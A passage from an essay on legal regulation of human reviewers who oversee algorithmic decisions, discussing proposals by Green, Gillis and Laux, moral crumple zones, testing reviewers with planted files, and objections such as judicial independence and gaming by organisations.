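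Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in all three fields can kill people, and that such expensive regulation may be less justified elsewhere. Mistakes are also harder to detect in benefits decisions than on railroads, because an office can stop an honest claimant's benefits without ever learning that it was wrong. Railroad regulators get some of their evidence from accidents, while a regulator of benefits offices would have to make somebody look for mistakes.

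Good design can't replace skilled people either, and nuclear law regulates both the control room and the operators. But good design helps every reviewer at once, including those who would do badly on a test.

### Showing that review works

Green wants agencies to produce evidence before they rely on a human reviewer. Currently, an agency may use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it, and critics have to show that the oversight fails. Green would reverse this and require the agency to justify both the algorithm and the oversight in a written report.

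The report would start with the kind of decision, and Green asks how much discretion it needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is given the stakes. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most of the decision, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. They should also do so in the mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. In the benefits office, matching declared wages with tax records would need little discretion, while judging whether two people live as a couple would need much more.

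If the agency still wants people and software to decide together, it would have to test the combination, first with volunteers and then with the staff who will do the job. It would also need a plan to monitor them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for this is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

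This proposal does not regulate reviewers individually, and it would apply before anyone had been harmed. Its main weakness is that results from a trial may not last, just as the early effects of Kentucky's bail reform faded. Monitoring is therefore at least as important as the first test. Green gives the example of tracking overrides to check for racial disparities, but this would not show which overrides were right. To find that out, an agency could also plant test cases or reinvestigate a sample of its decisions.

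Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the narrower proposal that regulators assess and monitor the decisions that people and algorithms make together. In her ECGI article *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"*, she observes that many laws require a human decision-maker but call for testing the algorithm as if it decided alone. A Canadian directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases but requires bias tests only for the automated system.

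An algorithm that passes a fairness test on its own can still lead to unfair decisions. Gillis, Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin built a mathematical model in which removing a protected characteristic such as sex from an algorithm can increase inequality if the person using it is biased. For example, if hiring software ignores sex, a recruiter who wrongly believes that women are worse at a job can mark down every woman's score. Software that took sex into account might have given the recruiter evidence against that belief.

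EU aviation law already tests some combinations in this way. The European Commission requires separate approvals for an explosive detection dog, its handler, and the two as a team. The approval procedure must simulate each place where they will work, and the approval lasts at most 12 months. The Commission also counts a person who examines a body scanner's images as an integral part of the detection system. The law could similarly require a benefits office to show how accurate its software is, how well its caseworkers judge files, and how many errors remain when the two are combined.

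Crootof and colleagues complained that the 2021 draft of the AI Act made no one responsible for people and machine as a whole, because users mainly had to follow the supplier's instructions. The final Act gives deployers more duties but doesn't require them to measure the combined result.

Johann Laux borrows an idea from democratic theory that he calls *institutionalised distrust*. Democracies limit officials' terms, require them to give reasons, divide decisions among them and let courts review those decisions, so that they don't have to rely on officials being wise and honest. Laux argues that law should treat the people who oversee AI in the same way, by assuming that some will be incompetent or have bad incentives and designing institutions to cope.

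This could mean several layers of checking. Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, distinguish between people who correct single outputs, people who watch results over time and can change the software or the staffing, and people who enforce legal and contractual obligations. The second group can see unfair patterns that are invisible in a single case.

No arrangement can completely avoid the problem of who checks the last layer of review. The layers don't have to be perfect to be useful, but each one, like a second caseworker, has to catch errors that the others miss.

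### Blaming the nearest person

The main argument against personal penalties for careless reviewers is that the reviewer is often the wrong person to punish, even if reports of doctors allegedly denying insurance claims in 1.2 seconds make such penalties appealing. The anthropologist M.C. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation at a person's expense.

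Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where people blamed the operators for a partial meltdown. The operators made mistakes, but the control room had misled them. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the plant had no sensor showing how much water covered the reactor, and an instrument indicated that an open valve was closed.

Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and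 the companies more responsible for the arrest.

Personal liability can also make reviewers less willing to correct errors. Many American states require doctors to consult a risk score before prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs. The company behind the score says it does not replace a doctor's judgment, and researchers worry that it wrongly flags some cancer patients. But Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A doctor who refuses to prescribe to a patient in pain runs much less legal risk.

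A caseworker could face the same imbalance. Suppose clearing a fraudulent claim is ten times as bad for the caseworker as confirming a wrong flag, because fraud eventually comes to light and few claimants appeal. A rational caseworker who wanted only to minimise the expected harm to themselves would clear a flag only when more than 91 percent sure that it was wrong, so many honest claimants would lose their payments.

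The case for personal accountability is that people take more care when they have to answer for their work, and there is some evidence for this. In a flight simulator experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Similar instructions had made no significant difference to professional pilots. Even the result with students supports something much milder than a fine, because they only had to explain themselves to an experimenter. An office could similarly ask caseworkers to discuss their test results with a colleague, as the mammography rules nearly do.

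Personal penalties are easier to defend for deliberate wrongdoing, such as taking bribes or recording checks that never happened, because better working conditions won't stop a reviewer who intends to cheat. For ordinary mistakes, Green suggests making a reviewer's accountability depend on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably be expected to oversee it. Reactor operators have personal duties, but they also have training, drills and a control room designed for the job, and few reviewers of algorithms have as much support.

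### What an employer can measure

The employer controls most of the conditions for reliable review. It decides whom to hire, how many files reviewers get, what they can see and whether to reward them for agreeing with the software. The agencies could have given a Michigan fraud examiner permission to depart from the software's rules and a Dutch official the reasons for a risk score, but a fine would have provided neither.

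An employer can also measure reviewers without punishing them, as the feedback from planted X-ray images and the mammography audits show. A regulator does not need individual results. In an office with 20 caseworkers, giving each about four planted files could supply the 81 or so known errors needed for a rough estimate of the office's detection rate. Estimating each caseworker's rate equally well would take 81 files per person, or 1,620 in total.

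The combined figure can hide large differences between caseworkers, however. A detection rate of 60 percent could mean that every caseworker catches 60 percent of wrong flags, or that half of them catch 90 percent and the other half 30. In the second case, a claimant's income would depend on which caseworker reviewed the file. It would probably be sensible to follow the mammography rules, which require both combined and individual figures. An office could report the combined figure to a regulator and use the individual ones to decide which caseworkers need help.

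The law could require an organisation that relies on human review to measure, at least once a year, how many wrong outputs its reviewers fix and how many correct outputs they change. If the review added more errors than it removed, the organisation would have to change it or justify keeping it for another reason, such as giving claimants a hearing.

Employers might respond by sacking whoever scored worst, which would turn a duty on the organisation into a penalty for the individual. The rules for airport screeners limit this risk by requiring retraining after a failed test, though they still allow the agency to remove someone whose record stays poor. Allowing removal seems right, because claimants have a stronger interest in competent caseworkers than an incompetent caseworker has in keeping that particular job.

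### Objections to measuring reviewers

Judges are the hardest case, because a government that can grade judges can put pressure on them. France has gone furthest in preventing this, with a 2019 law that makes it a crime to reuse judges' identities from published rulings to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The law would probably stop a French researcher from using such rulings to compare named judges the way Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges in an American city.

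The French law protects judges from commercial profiling and from litigants looking for a favourable court, but it also makes it harder to discover that a judge treats some defendants worse than others. Judicial independence does not require a law this strict. Researchers can measure the effect of a risk score with a randomised trial, as in Dane County, and if enough judges take part, they can publish the results without identifying anyone. Judges could also give each other confidential feedback, with no role for the ministry that pays them. These measures would show whether the score helps judges in general, but they would not let anyone remove a judge who consistently made the results worse. A country that values judicial independence may have to accept that limit.

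Most reviewers are ordinary employees, and their concern is surveillance. An office that plants test files, times every click and records each mistake could make the job miserable. It might also let software decide which caseworkers to dismiss, who would then need the same protection as the claimants. But an office can measure accuracy without recording everything a person does. It can tell staff that it plants test files without saying which ones, show them their results, limit what managers may use those results for, and delete old records. A few planted files a month are less intrusive than constant screen monitoring and provide better evidence of accuracy.

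People will try to game any target that matters to them. Counting false overrides stops a caseworker from scoring well just by clearing every flag, but organisations can cheat too, and have more to gain from it. An office that writes its own test can plant errors that everyone will find, then report an excellent detection rate. The reactor rules address this by requiring the regulator to approve the examinations that plants write for new operators, and by forbidding anyone to compromise a test. A benefits regulator could supply some of the test files itself or send in undercover claimants, much as investigators did at the airports. Some gaming would remain, but if the regulator never measured reviewers, an office could claim that its reviewers were good without testing them at all.

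The most serious objection is that some decisions have no agreed right answer. Crootof and colleagues ask how anyone could verify that a person is protecting fundamental rights, when people define fairness and discrimination differently and the definition changes the result. They also doubt that a single reviewer can legitimately choose the definition. A test with set answers to such questions would mostly reward caseworkers for agreeing with whoever wrote it.

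Many decisions combine a question like this with ordinary facts. Even while the definition of a couple is unsettled, an office can test whether its caseworkers find a shared bank account in the file. Once a legislature settles or at least narrows the definition, the office can also test whether caseworkers apply it consistently.

That still leaves decisions such as whether a defendant's liberty is worth a small risk to the public. The law can require that the judge have time to listen, see the evidence and give reasons. It can also require that the risk score be accurate and that the judge know what it means. These requirements can give the judge meaningful control over the decision, but no test can certify that the judge weighs liberty and risk correctly.
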